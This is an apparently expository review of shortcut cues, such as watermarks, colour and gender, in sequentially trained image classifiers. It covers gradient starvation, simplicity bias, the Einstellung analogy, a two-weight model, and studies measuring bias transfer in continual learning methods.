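# Shortcut cues and rigidity in sequentially trained neural networks: detection and mitigation

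## Shortcut cues, sequential training and the meaning of rigidity

Shortcut-induced rigidity is a proposed failure of neural networks that learn several tasks one after another. A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights, which training changes step by step until the network's answers match the labels in the data. If an easy, incidental feature of the data predicts the label, the network can learn to rely on that feature. It may then keep relying on it in the next task and fail to learn what the new classes look like. Gu and Shi (2025) named the problem in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*. They discuss it alongside catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, which has dominated research on sequential training for about a decade. Few experiments test rigidity directly, and most of those use image classifiers of modest size.

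### Shortcut cues and core features

Most of the pictures in the "carton" class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, carry a watermark, and networks trained on ImageNet learn to associate the watermark with the label. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) recounts that such a network will label an unrelated picture "carton" if someone adds a watermark to it.

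The watermark is a shortcut cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. The flaps, edges and boxy shape of a carton are core features, which define the class and still predict the label when the cue is missing or misleading. Backgrounds can also act as cues, and a classifier that relies on the sky to recognise birds may fail on a bird photographed anywhere else. Colour can be a cue if most pictures of one class are greyscale and most pictures of another are not.

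A small invented dataset shows why a network might rely on a cue. It contains 100 photographs of cartons, 95 of them watermarked, and 100 of suitcases, 5 of them watermarked. The rule "watermark means carton" labels 190 of the 200 correctly, an accuracy of 95%, without using shape. Those 190 photographs are cue-aligned, meaning that the cue points to the right label, and the other 10 are cue-conflicting. Researchers also divide such data into groups of examples that share a class label and a cue value. This dataset has four groups, and the rule is always wrong on two of them (cartons without a watermark and suitcases with one). Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore zero. Training exerts little pressure to correct this, because only 10 of the 200 examples contradict the rule. If none did, the data could not distinguish the cue from the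 core feature, and doing so would require outside knowledge of what a carton is.

### Training on one task after another

In sequential training, called continual learning in the research literature, a network learns a series of tasks and starts each one with the weights from the previous task. *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the aim as finding a single set of weights that minimises the total expected loss over all tasks so far, where the loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. But little or none of the old data remains available, so the network cannot compute its loss on the earlier tasks, and training lowers the loss on the current task without controlling the loss on the others. Some experiments allow many passes over each task's data (offline learning), and others allow only one pass through a stream of small batches (online learning).

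Researchers distinguish three settings by what the network must decide at test time. For example, the first task might be to tell cartons from suitcases and the second to tell mugs from bottles. In the task-incremental setting, the network receives the task's identity along with each picture, so for a mug it chooses only between "mug" and "bottle", usually through an output layer reserved for that task. In the class-incremental setting, the network does not receive the task's identity and must choose among all four labels. Li and colleagues describe this as the most challenging setting, because the network has to separate classes, such as cartons and mugs, that never appeared together in training. In the domain-incremental setting, the labels stay the same but the pictures change, for example from cartons and suitcases in a studio to cartons and suitcases in a warehouse.

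An old cue can cause different problems in each setting. In the domain-incremental warehouse, a network that has learned to identify cartons by their watermarks can keep applying that rule unchanged. In the class-incremental setting, it may classify a watermarked mug as a carton. The task-incremental setting rules out that error because "carton" is not among the available answers, but the features that detect watermarks remain, and the network can use them for the second task.

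Every method for sequential training has to balance stability, the preservation of what the network has learned, against plasticity, its capacity to learn something new. Two crude procedures are the extremes. Fine-tuning continues training the network on the new data without protecting what it learned before, and freezing stops the inherited weights from changing. Most methods fall between the two and have a setting that the user can adjust towards either.

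### How the main methods prevent forgetting

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. After a task it estimates an importance Iᵢ for each weight, based on how sensitive the network's predictions are to that weight. On the next task it minimises

L(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Iᵢ (wᵢ − vᵢ)²

where L is the loss on the new task, wᵢ the current value of a weight, vᵢ its value at the end of the old task, and λ the strength of the penalty. A large λ favours stability. The online version keeps one running estimate of importance instead of a separate one for each past task.

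Learning without forgetting (LwF) preserves the network's outputs while letting individual weights change, and it needs no stored images from earlier tasks. Before training on a new task, the method runs that task's images through the old network and records the outputs. It then trains the network to reproduce those outputs, a technique known as distillation, while also training it on the new labels.

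Experience replay (ER) keeps a small sample of old examples in a replay buffer and mixes them into the batches for the new task. Dark Experience Replay++ (DER++) also stores the raw output scores the network gave each example when it was saved, and trains the network to match both those scores and the true labels. The scores carry more information than the labels, for instance that a certain carton looked somewhat like a suitcase.

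Deep generative replay (DGR) replaces the buffer with a second network that learns to imitate the old images. The old classifier labels these imitations, and the new classifier trains on them together with the real data of the new task. The method's performance depends heavily on how faithful the imitations are.

Gradient projection memory (GPM) restricts the direction in which weights may move. After each task, it identifies the main directions of the task's internal signals in each layer. During training on the next task, GPM subtracts the part of each weight update that lies along those directions, so the network's response to old inputs changes very little.

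Other methods give each task its own parameters. After each task, PackNet prunes the least important weights, freezes the rest, and reuses the pruned weights for the next task. It must know the task's identity at test time to select the right weights. Progressive networks freeze the existing network and add a new column of layers for each task, with connections that let the new column use the old features. Performance on old tasks cannot degrade, but the network grows with every task.

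Methods that adapt a large pre-trained model form a newer family, and Li and colleagues report that research is gradually moving in that direction.

None of the protective mechanisms described here distinguishes a core feature from a cue. If the network recognises cartons by their watermarks, EWC will treat the weights that detect watermarks as important and limit changes to them. A buffer that samples the carton pictures at random will contain mostly watermarked ones. Gu and Shi suggest that protection against forgetting could preserve reliance on cues in this way, but they do not report this as a finding.

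### The Einstellung effect

The word "rigidity" comes from psychology. In 1942 Abraham Luchins published experiments on what he called Einstellung (German for "attitude"), the tendency to repeat a practised method when a better one is available. In his best-known task, people measure out a quantity of water with three jars. *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012) used a computer version, with problems such as measuring 100 units using jars that hold 21, 127 and 3. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems that only this formula solves, people are given jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a goal of 18. The practised method still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but many people miss the simpler solution of adding 15 and 3.

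Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, reports that college freshmen in one of Luchins's groups gave the long solution 77% of the time on the first two problems that allowed both a long and a short one. Luchins believed that practice beyond a single problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this by randomly assigning 81 students to between 0 and 40 practice problems. Of those with no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two test problems. The share was 22% after one practice problem, 0% after ten and 7% after forty. Each condition had few students, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall decline was clear and contradicts Luchins's belief.

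Shulman reasonably objected that a person who has mastered the long formula can apply it in seconds, so looking for a shorter one might take more time than it saves. Persisting with the long formula could then be sensible. This objection does not apply to the "extinction" problems, where the practised method gives a wrong answer. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 units and a goal of 6, the long formula yields 9, while 14 − 8 = 6. In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, 95% of the unpractised students solved the extinction problem, compared with 43% of those who had practised forty times.

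Eye movements suggest how the block arises. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) describes an earlier study in which expert chess players found a familiar five-move checkmate and were then supposed to look for a shorter one. The players said they were searching for it, but their gaze kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar solution.

The comparison with neural networks works well in one respect, because the unpractised students correspond to a scratch baseline. This is a network of the same design that starts from random weights and trains only on the new task. If the experienced network does worse than this baseline, the cause is something in its earlier training rather than the difficulty of the new task.

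The analogy is looser in three other ways. First, Luchins's subjects kept using a laborious method and overlooked an easy one, whereas a network with a cue habit relies on the easy feature and neglects those that take more training to learn. Second, Greenberg and colleagues told their participants to find the simplest and shortest solution. A network receives no such instruction. It is trained only to lower its loss, and a watermark that does so is as useful as the shape of a box. Third, in the experiment that introduced the term, Gu and Shi's cue, a small magenta patch, appears only in the second task. The first task can therefore pass on general features and a resistance to change, but not a habit of using the patch. A faithful copy of the water-jar design would put the cue in both tasks.

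### Three failures and two senses of rigidity

Lee and colleagues measure forgetting on each earlier task as the best accuracy the network ever reached on that task minus its current accuracy, then average the result over all earlier tasks. A network that once classified 90% of the carton and suitcase pictures correctly and now classifies 60% correctly has forgotten 30 percentage points on that task.

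In general loss of plasticity, a network that has been trained for a long time may learn any new task less well than a fresh network would, whether or not the data contain a cue. Intransigence, a common measure, can miss this decline. Lee and colleagues define it as the accuracy that plain fine-tuning reaches on each new task minus the accuracy that the method under study reaches, averaged over tasks. Because the fine-tuned network has been through the same earlier tasks, a decline that affects both networks equally cancels out. Comparison with a network trained from scratch on the new task would reveal it.

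Shortcut-induced rigidity also concerns new tasks, but it depends on which features the network learns. Suppose the second task is to tell crates from barrels, and the crates carry watermarks. A network that already responds to watermarks may score well within a few passes over the data and learn almost nothing about crates. Its accuracy stays high as long as the watermarks are there. Neither a test on the old cartons nor an ordinary test on watermarked crates would expose the problem.

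The word "rigidity" is ambiguous here. Gu and Shi describe it as something that "throttles the acquisition" of new skills, which suggests slow learning. Yet the warning pattern in their diagnostic, the Einstellung Rigidity Index, includes fast learning. The network trained on earlier tasks reaches a set accuracy well before one trained from scratch, finishes at least as high while the cue is present, and depends more on the cue. Crooks and McNeil's study shows how a learner can be both fast and rigid. Students who practised once averaged 32 seconds on their last practice problem and those who practised forty times averaged 18, but the second group did far worse on the extinction problem.

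We cannot determine which of these is happening from a learning curve alone. Slow progress may come from a strict penalty on weight changes or from general loss of plasticity, with no cue involved. Fast progress may come from reliance on the watermark, or from edges and shapes that the network learned from cartons and that also work for crates. An experimenter has to remove the watermark and retest the network to distinguish these two causes.

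## Why a learned cue gets in the way of later learning

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in small steps that lower the loss. Examples that the network already classifies correctly and confidently contribute little to these steps. If the network learns early in training to classify most examples correctly from one cue, little error remains to drive further learning. A model with two weights is enough to show this, and it also gives predictions for a second task.

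### A model with two weights

Suppose every picture of a carton has a blue stamp and every picture of a suitcase has a red one. The model receives two numbers for each picture. Shape, the core feature, is +1 for a carton and −1 for a suitcase. Stamp colour, the cue, is +3 for blue and −3 for red, where the larger magnitude represents a stronger signal. The model multiplies the cue by a weight u and the core feature by a weight v, adds the results, and answers "carton" if the sum is positive and "suitcase" if it is negative.

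The margin m is the size of that sum, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Here m = 3u + v for every picture. Training minimises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to these amounts:

- core weight v: σ(−m)
- cue weight u: 3σ(−m)

The multiplier σ(−m) = 1/(1 + eᵐ) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. When both weights are zero, the margin m is 0 and the multiplier is 0.5. At a margin of 4, the multiplier is about 0.018, so the core weight grows about 28 times more slowly than at the start.

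The cue interferes with the core feature only indirectly, by removing most of the error that both weights learn from. The cue weight grows three times as fast as the core weight, and each unit of it adds three times as much to the margin, so the cue supplies nine tenths of the margin throughout. When the margin reaches 4, u is 1.2 and v is 0.4. Without the stamp, the model would still choose the correct answer but give it a probability of only 60%, and glare or an odd camera angle could change the model's choice.

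The margin m grows at a rate of 10σ(−m), which gives m + eᵐ − 1 = 10t, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The margin reaches 4 at t = 5.8. Without the stamps, the 10 in the equation would become 1, and the core weight would reach 1.63 in the same time, about four times its value with the stamps. Longer training on the stamped data closes little of this gap, because the core weight grows so slowly that it is still only 0.69 at t = 100.

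A few cue-conflicting examples can strengthen the core feature more than a large number of ordinary ones. Suppose that the trained model is now given 190 pictures with the usual stamps and 10 with the wrong ones. The 190 have a margin of 4 and together raise the core weight by 3.4 units per step. The 10 have a margin of −3.2 and together raise it by 9.6, and they also lower the cue weight. A cue without exceptions is therefore the worst case for learning the core feature.

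### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. In its example, one feature appears in every picture of a class and another in only some, and the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) then gave a general definition, in which feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 reduces the trained network's response to feature 2. The stamp model behaves this way, since raising the cue's strength from 3 to 4 lowers the core weight at a margin of 4 from 0.40 to 0.24.

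Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one under fairly restrictive conditions: the network must be so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights, there must be two classes, and the two features must overlap slightly in the examples they cover. They also ran experiments outside these conditions. In one, a small network had to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the best boundary was curved, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight boundary could separate them, with a very narrow gap on either side, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisers did not change this.

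Their test on coloured handwritten digits (Colored MNIST) is closer to the carton example. The network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 80–90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 91.1% on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the margin from growing so large that the gradient vanishes. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits. They chose the settings for all methods with access to the test conditions, so these figures show what is possible rather than what a user could expect.

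Both networks scored 9.4% on blank images that contained only the misleading colour, so both had learned the colour rule. The penalised network had also learned the shapes, which usually determined its predictions on complete images. This helps to explain the improvement, because learning the cue did less damage than failing to learn anything else.

A network can also rely on a cue because it is simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. One of their datasets places a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. To find out which half the network used, they shuffled one half at a time across the images. The network's scores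 no longer separated the classes at all when the digits were shuffled, but separated them as well as before when the photographs were, so the network had ignored the vehicles completely.

In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones. The stamp model cannot reproduce this result, because its two features are equally simple and both perfectly predictive. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data, where it is easy to say what a feature is, and they give a formal definition of simplicity bias and a proof for networks with one hidden layer. It is less certain how far networks ignore complex features this completely in ordinary photographs, and Shah and colleagues offer the wider claim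 as a conjecture.

Both effects can be useful. If the dominant feature remains valid at test time, ignoring weaker features protects the network from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Pezeshki and colleagues make this point about starvation, and it explains why a cue that remains throughout a series of tasks may cause no visible problems.

### Which features come first

The cue in the stamp model has two separate properties: how well it predicts the label and how strong its signal is. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, and they built artificial data in which each can vary independently. Deep non-linear networks relied on the more available features more than was statistically optimal, and could favour a highly available feature over a more predictive one.

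Outside such controlled data, the two properties are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose with the correlation between cue and label. The measure also failed to detect the shortcut that the network learned later on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds with more than one shortcut. Ranking features by learning speed can therefore miss a cue that another cue has delayed, which matters for methods that use early training dynamics to search for unknown cues.

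Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, directly tracked the order in which a network learned colour and digit shape. In their version of Colored MNIST, 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high digits were green. The network learned colour rapidly at the start, and digit shape became dominant only later. Colour also accounted for more of the variation among the raw images than digit class did (25.4% against 16.6%), which fits their argument that networks first learn the directions in which the data vary most.

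The later shift to shape is consistent with the arithmetic for cue-conflicting examples, since one image in ten contradicted the colour rule. But a network can also reduce its error on those images by memorising their individual noise. Li, Gai and Zhang found that adding random noise to the inputs increased reliance on colour, even though the noise carried no information about the label. Their explanation is that the network can memorise the noise, which weakens the pressure to learn shape.

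Smaller batches, which make each training step more random, reduced reliance on colour. One explanation models training as a game in which each training example is a player. An example has two strategies, pushing the network towards the core feature or towards the shortcut, and its payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread. In the long run, every example in this game adopts the shortcut strategy if the network trains on the whole dataset at once, but the core strategy if it trains on random batches.

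This theory depends on strong assumptions. Separate groups of neurons must already exist for the two features, and the division into batches only approximates real mini-batch training. In a layer of 32 neurons, three served to identify the digit class and one the colour, which gives the first assumption some support. Training on batches of 128 gave a test accuracy of 98.06%, against 97.10% for training on the whole dataset at once, but this is weak evidence about reliance on colour because the test images had the same colour correlation as the training images. The examples' gradients are more informative, since they grouped by digit class after mini-batch training and by colour after full-batch training.

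The timing of the switch from cue to core feature could matter a good deal in sequential training. If a task ends before the switch, as it might in online learning, the next task starts with a network that has learned mostly the cue. These experiments each used a single task, so they do not test what happens when the next one begins.

### Carrying the cue into a second task

The two-weight model can go on to learn a second task, telling crates (+1) from barrels (−1). It keeps the same output and the cue weight of 1.2 from the first task, but the new shapes need a new core weight, which starts at zero. A baseline trained from scratch starts with both weights at zero. Both networks get as much training on the second task as the first task required.

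| Stamp in the second task | Starting margin | Starting accuracy | Final core weight, inherited network | Final core weight, scratch baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists (blue crates, red barrels) | 3.6 | 100% | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Disappears (no stamps) | 0 | 50% | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Reverses (red crates, blue barrels) | −3.6 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.40 |

If the cue persists, the inherited network classifies every picture correctly before it learns anything about crates. Its multiplier starts at 0.027, compared with 0.5 for the baseline, and its core weight ends at less than a quarter of the baseline's.

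If the cue disappears, the network loses its head start. The old cue weight has no input, so the network starts at chance and then learns exactly as fast as the baseline. The cue has a less obvious drawback if the second task shows the same cartons and suitcases without stamps. The old core weight carries over, but at only 0.40, whereas a first task without stamps would have raised it to 1.63.

A reversed cue causes the most visible failure. Accuracy starts at zero, below chance, and the network must first unlearn its old rule. In this model that happens quickly, because confident mistakes produce large gradients, and the margin returns to zero after about 8% of the training time. Those mistakes also increase the core weight, which ends at nearly twice the baseline's value. The cue weight ends at −1.05, so the network now uses the cue in the opposite direction.

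Under these predictions, the persistent cue harms new learning the most and measured accuracy the least. The other two rows may be too optimistic for real networks, because the two-weight model only weighs ready-made features. A deep network must build its features layer by layer, and its early layers may have stopped responding to shape. Li, Gai and Zhang remark that a network that has learned a great deal about a shortcut early on becomes very hard to steer away from it. They offer this as a practical observation, without proof, and nothing in the model would produce this effect.

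### The argument from a poor starting point

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning* that a learned cue slows learning on the next task even without a reversal. They use this argument to support DropTop, a method that suppresses suspected cue features during training. Suppose a network has learned to recognise birds by the sky, and sky also appears in the next task's pictures. The sky then no longer distinguishes between the classes, so the network has to find a new feature, starting from weights devoted to the old one. Kim and colleagues conclude that it converges more slowly than an unbiased network would.

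A cue that occurs in both tasks may still distinguish classes, depending on which classes the network must tell apart. In the class-incremental setting they study, a network that has seen birds against the sky must later separate them from aeroplanes against the sky, so the sky no longer distinguishes the two. But if only one of the new classes has a sky background, the cue still separates the new classes from each other, and the two-weight model predicts a fast start on the new task.

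Kim and colleagues' definitions are also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. They call a feature a shortcut if it responds strongly to the classes seen so far and also responds to unseen classes. A detector for straight edges, learned from cartons and useful for crates, would meet that definition. A non-shortcut feature must respond only weakly to unseen classes, and it is unclear why features that barely respond to the next task's pictures should make a better starting point for learning it. In the proof, Kim and colleagues assert that the starting point is poor but do not calculate a rate of convergence. They compare that starting point with an unbiased network's, not with random weights.

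Kim and colleagues supported the argument with a small experiment on digits in which each digit had its own colour. A network with a replay buffer first learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3. Its accuracy on the second pair rose more slowly than that of a network trained on ordinary digits. They attribute the slow rise to the red and green features from the first task, which did not apply to the second. In that explanation new cues replace the old one, whereas the proof assumes that the tasks share a cue. The two networks also trained on different images in the second task. Training a network from scratch on the coloured 2s and 3s would show how much of the delay came from the first task.

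A longer experiment used four tasks made from photographs. One network saw only the backgrounds and another only the foreground objects. After the first task, their accuracies were similar, at 54.4% and 54.0%. After the fourth, the background network's accuracy was 16.3% and the foreground network's was 21.2%. The gap was only 0.7 points when the networks learned all classes together, so training on backgrounds alone reduced accuracy more in sequential training than in joint training. But the background network also forgot more, and accuracy at the end of a task reflects forgetting as well as slow learning. Neither network saw both a cue and a core feature, so the experiment cannot show whether learning one prevents a network from learning the other.

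### Loss of plasticity as a rival explanation

A network may also learn a new task poorly for reasons unrelated to a cue. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of an image dataset and then on all of it. These "warm-started" networks fitted the training data but classified new images less accurately than networks trained from random weights on the full dataset. Both halves came from the same source, so no cue changed between the two stages.

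*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) studied much longer sequences, in which each task was to tell two classes of ImageNet pictures apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. Possible causes include neurons that no longer respond to any input, weights that have grown very large, and internal features that have become too alike. A general cause cannot be ruled out in experiments on cues just because they often use only two tasks. The decline in accuracy took many tasks to develop, but the warm-start effect appeared after a single earlier stage of training.

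Telling the two explanations apart requires a third network, trained on the same first-task pictures but with the stamps assigned at random. Both explanations predict that the inherited network may do worse than a baseline trained from scratch, so comparing only those two is not enough. The third network gets the same amount of training, but the stamp doesn't help it predict the class. If general loss of plasticity is the cause, both inherited networks should fall behind the baseline by similar amounts, including on new classes that never carry a stamp. A cue habit should mainly affect the network that learned to rely on the stamp, and mainly on tasks where stamps appear.

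Adding cue-conflicting examples, here pictures with the wrong stamp, is another way to test which problem a network has. A starved network learns little about shape because it makes too few errors, so these pictures should quickly revive its learning. A network that has lost plasticity already makes many errors but fails to learn from them, so the pictures should help it much less. A network could also have both problems, in which case the pictures would close only part of the gap.

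Gu and Shi included part of this design in their 2025 experiment. Half of the classes in their second task had no patch, and on those classes every sequentially trained network did better than the baseline trained from scratch. A general loss of plasticity therefore probably does not explain any deficit on the patched classes. The experiment does not show the effect of an inherited cue, because the first task had no patch.

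## How dependence on a cue passes from one task to another

A network that learns to rely on a cue in one task can keep relying on it in a later task where the cue predicts nothing. Researchers call this bias transfer. Some of the evidence comes from transfer learning, in which an engineer trains a network on a large source dataset and then adapts it to a smaller target dataset. This is a sequence of two tasks in which it is acceptable for the network to forget the first. Continual learning methods are designed to prevent forgetting, so they might transfer more of the network's reliance on the cue.

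### Cues that survive fine-tuning

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) starts from a linear classifier. For a target example with inputs x and label y (0 or 1), gradient descent changes the weights w by a multiple of (σ(w·x) − y)x, which is always a multiple of x. So if the cue never appears in the target data, no update changes its weight. Likewise, the cue weight in the two-weight model stayed the same when the stamps disappeared, and it would have affected the answer as soon as a stamp reappeared.

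To test whether deep networks do this, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. They trained a network on these data and adapted it to other image datasets without squares. They then counted how often adding the square to a correctly classified picture made the adapted network misclassify it. Networks whose source data included the square made more of these errors than networks whose source data did not. The effect was larger when only a new last layer was trained (frozen features) than when all the weights were (full fine-tuning). After full fine-tuning, several other network designs were less sensitive to the square than the main one, ResNet-18. Putting the square on more of the source pictures made the source network more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted network.

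Salman and colleagues next tried to remove the dependence by spreading squares evenly across the target classes, so that the square gave no information about the class. This removed the dependence completely with full fine-tuning but not with frozen features.

A gender cue was more persistent. Salman and colleagues trained two networks to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. One network learned from skewed data, with 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women, and the other from a balanced set with 2,500 of each. They then adapted both networks to new faces, again with 2,500 in each group. The network first trained on skewed data remained more sensitive to gender, even after full fine-tuning.

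Salman and colleagues also found the effect with a cue they had neither planted nor exaggerated. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures associate a chain-like pattern with the class "chainlink fence". They fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, none of which is a fence. When they overlaid the pattern on the test pictures, the network's answers shifted heavily towards one of the ten classes. The answers of a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not shift in this way.

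Inherited dependence does not always survive fine-tuning, however. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, trained one network to tell men from women and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 pictures for each of 11 other facial attributes, and measured the gap between how often it wrongly reported the attribute in women and in men. For four of the 11 attributes, the gap was wider when they started from the gender network than from the most biased control. The inheritance was stronger when the attribute correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when it was harder to learn than gender. It disappeared with enough fine-tuning data, about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

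Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That fits the results for the yellow square, but the gender dependence in CelebA survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced pictures. Another possible reason is that Salman and colleagues used the same labels, old and young, in both stages, which would have left the network less error to learn from in the second stage.

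### Measuring transfer in continual learning

In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024; first version 2023), Lee, Jung and Moon extended the question to methods that protect old knowledge. They used three datasets, one for each setting of continual learning.

| Dataset | What the network must tell apart | Cue | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | Ten objects per task | Colour or greyscale | Task-incremental |
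| CelebA | Young and old faces | Gender | Domain-incremental |
| Split ImageNet-100 | Ten objects per task | Watermark (2023) or image noise (2024) | Class-incremental |

For colour and gender, they set the strength of the correlation at one of seven levels, from a skew of 0.5 to 0.99. At level 0, half the pictures in each CIFAR class are greyscale, so colour carries no information about the label. At level 6, five of a task's ten classes are 99% greyscale and the other five are 99% colour. The watermark experiment had only two levels, depending on whether a task included the carton class.

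Their main measure is the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR). It takes the test images that a network classifies correctly, changes only the cue in each, and reports the share that the network now gets wrong:

BMR = (correctly classified images that become misclassified when the cue changes) / (all correctly classified images)

Suppose a test set contains 100 photographs, each in colour and greyscale versions. Network A classifies 70 photographs correctly in both versions and 30 wrongly in both. It gets 140 of the 200 images right, an accuracy of 70%, and its BMR is zero. Network B classifies 55 photographs correctly in both versions, 30 in only one version and 15 in neither. It also gets 140 images right, but 30 of those answers become wrong when the other version of the photograph is used, so its BMR is 30/140, or 21%.

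A network can have a BMR above zero without having learned a cue, because removing the colour from a picture also removes real information, and a watermark can cover part of an object. It is therefore useful to compare the network with one whose earlier task had no correlation between cue and label.

Nobody can easily change only the gender of a face in a photograph, so for CelebA Lee and colleagues used the difference of classwise accuracy (DCA). For each class, they found the largest gap in accuracy between groups, and then averaged over the classes:

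DCA = (1/K) Σₖ maxₐ,ᵦ |Aₖ,ₐ − Aₖ,ᵦ|

Here K is the number of classes, and Aₖ,ₐ is the accuracy on pictures of class k with cue value a. A network that scores 90% on young women, 70% on young men, 65% on old women and 85% on old men has a DCA of 20 points. DCA is a rougher measure than BMR because it compares different people, who may differ in more than gender.

To measure transfer, Lee and colleagues trained each network twice on the same sequence, changing only one task's bias level between runs, and compared the two networks' BMR or DCA on a different task. They also kept the balance between stability and plasticity roughly constant across the comparison. They measured this balance as forgetting minus intransigence, rescaled for each method so that low values indicate stability and high values plasticity. They varied it through each method's own settings, such as the penalty strength in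 EWC or the buffer size in experience replay.

### Stability, plasticity and the direction of transfer

In the forward experiments, the first task was either unbiased or biased at level 6, and the second was always unbiased. Plain fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100S gave a BMR of 10.72% on the second task after an unbiased first task and 11.53% after a biased one. This 0.8-point difference, averaged over four runs, would be weak evidence alone, but the gap was larger for every continual learning method and mostly grew as the method was tuned for more stability.

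These results support Gu and Shi's suspicion that protecting a network against forgetting can also preserve its reliance on a cue. PackNet, which freezes old weights, passed this reliance from one task to another too.

Plain fine-tuning on CelebA was an exception. In the 2023 version of their study, Lee and colleagues report that its results overlapped whether or not the first task had a gender skew, and they infer that networks forget some kinds of cue more readily than others. This is hard to reconcile with Salman and colleagues' finding that dependence on gender survived fine-tuning. Both studies used gender as a cue for age in CelebA, and Lee and colleagues used the stronger skew (99% against 80%). The studies also differed in optimiser, length of training and how they divided the faces into tasks. Neither group tested whether any of these differences explains the disagreement.

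In the watermark experiment, with a replay buffer that kept all the first task's pictures, adding a watermark turned 16.28% of correct answers on the second task into errors if the first task had included cartons, and 13.78% if it had not. In the network that had learned cartons, 4.02% of the answers changed to "carton". The class-incremental setting makes this error possible because a watermarked mug can be classified as a carton. Some of the pictures labelled "carton" would probably have received another wrong label if the first task had not included cartons, since including them raised the share of answers turned into errors by only 2.5 points.

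Backward transfer followed the opposite pattern. Lee and colleagues kept the first task unbiased and varied the bias in the second. When the second task was biased, networks became more dependent on the cue in pictures from the first task, because training on the second task had changed weights that both tasks share. The effect was greatest with plain fine-tuning and grew as a method's settings favoured plasticity more. PackNet had no backward transfer because it never changes its answers on old tasks.

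Adjusting a method towards stability therefore reduces backward transfer but increases forward transfer. The best setting depends partly on which task contains the cue, which a user may not know in advance.

BMR can also hide backward transfer. In the watermark experiment with a small buffer, BMR on the first task was 29.36% when the second task included cartons and 29.44% when it did not, which suggests no transfer. But when cartons were included, 5.69% of the correct answers changed to "carton". The totals were similar because networks in the class-incremental setting tend to predict recently learned classes, and a watermark pushed many first-task pictures towards those classes whether or not cartons were among them. Lee and colleagues could not calculate BMR where fine-tuning had left a network with no correct answers on the first task.

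### Longer sequences and repeated cues

A colour bias in the first of ten CIFAR tasks could affect the last one. Lee and colleagues set the bias level to 6 in the first task and 0 in the other nine, and found that BMR on the tenth task was mostly higher than in a sequence with no biased task. The difference was greatest at the most stable settings. In the reverse experiment, a biased tenth task increased dependence on colour in the first task, mainly at the most plastic settings.

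Repeated exposure to the same cue made the dependence stronger. Lee and colleagues trained networks on sequences of five tasks with Learning without Forgetting and varied how many of the first four tasks were biased at level 4, from none to all four. BMR on the unbiased fifth task rose with the number of biased tasks, and it rose more when the method favoured stability.

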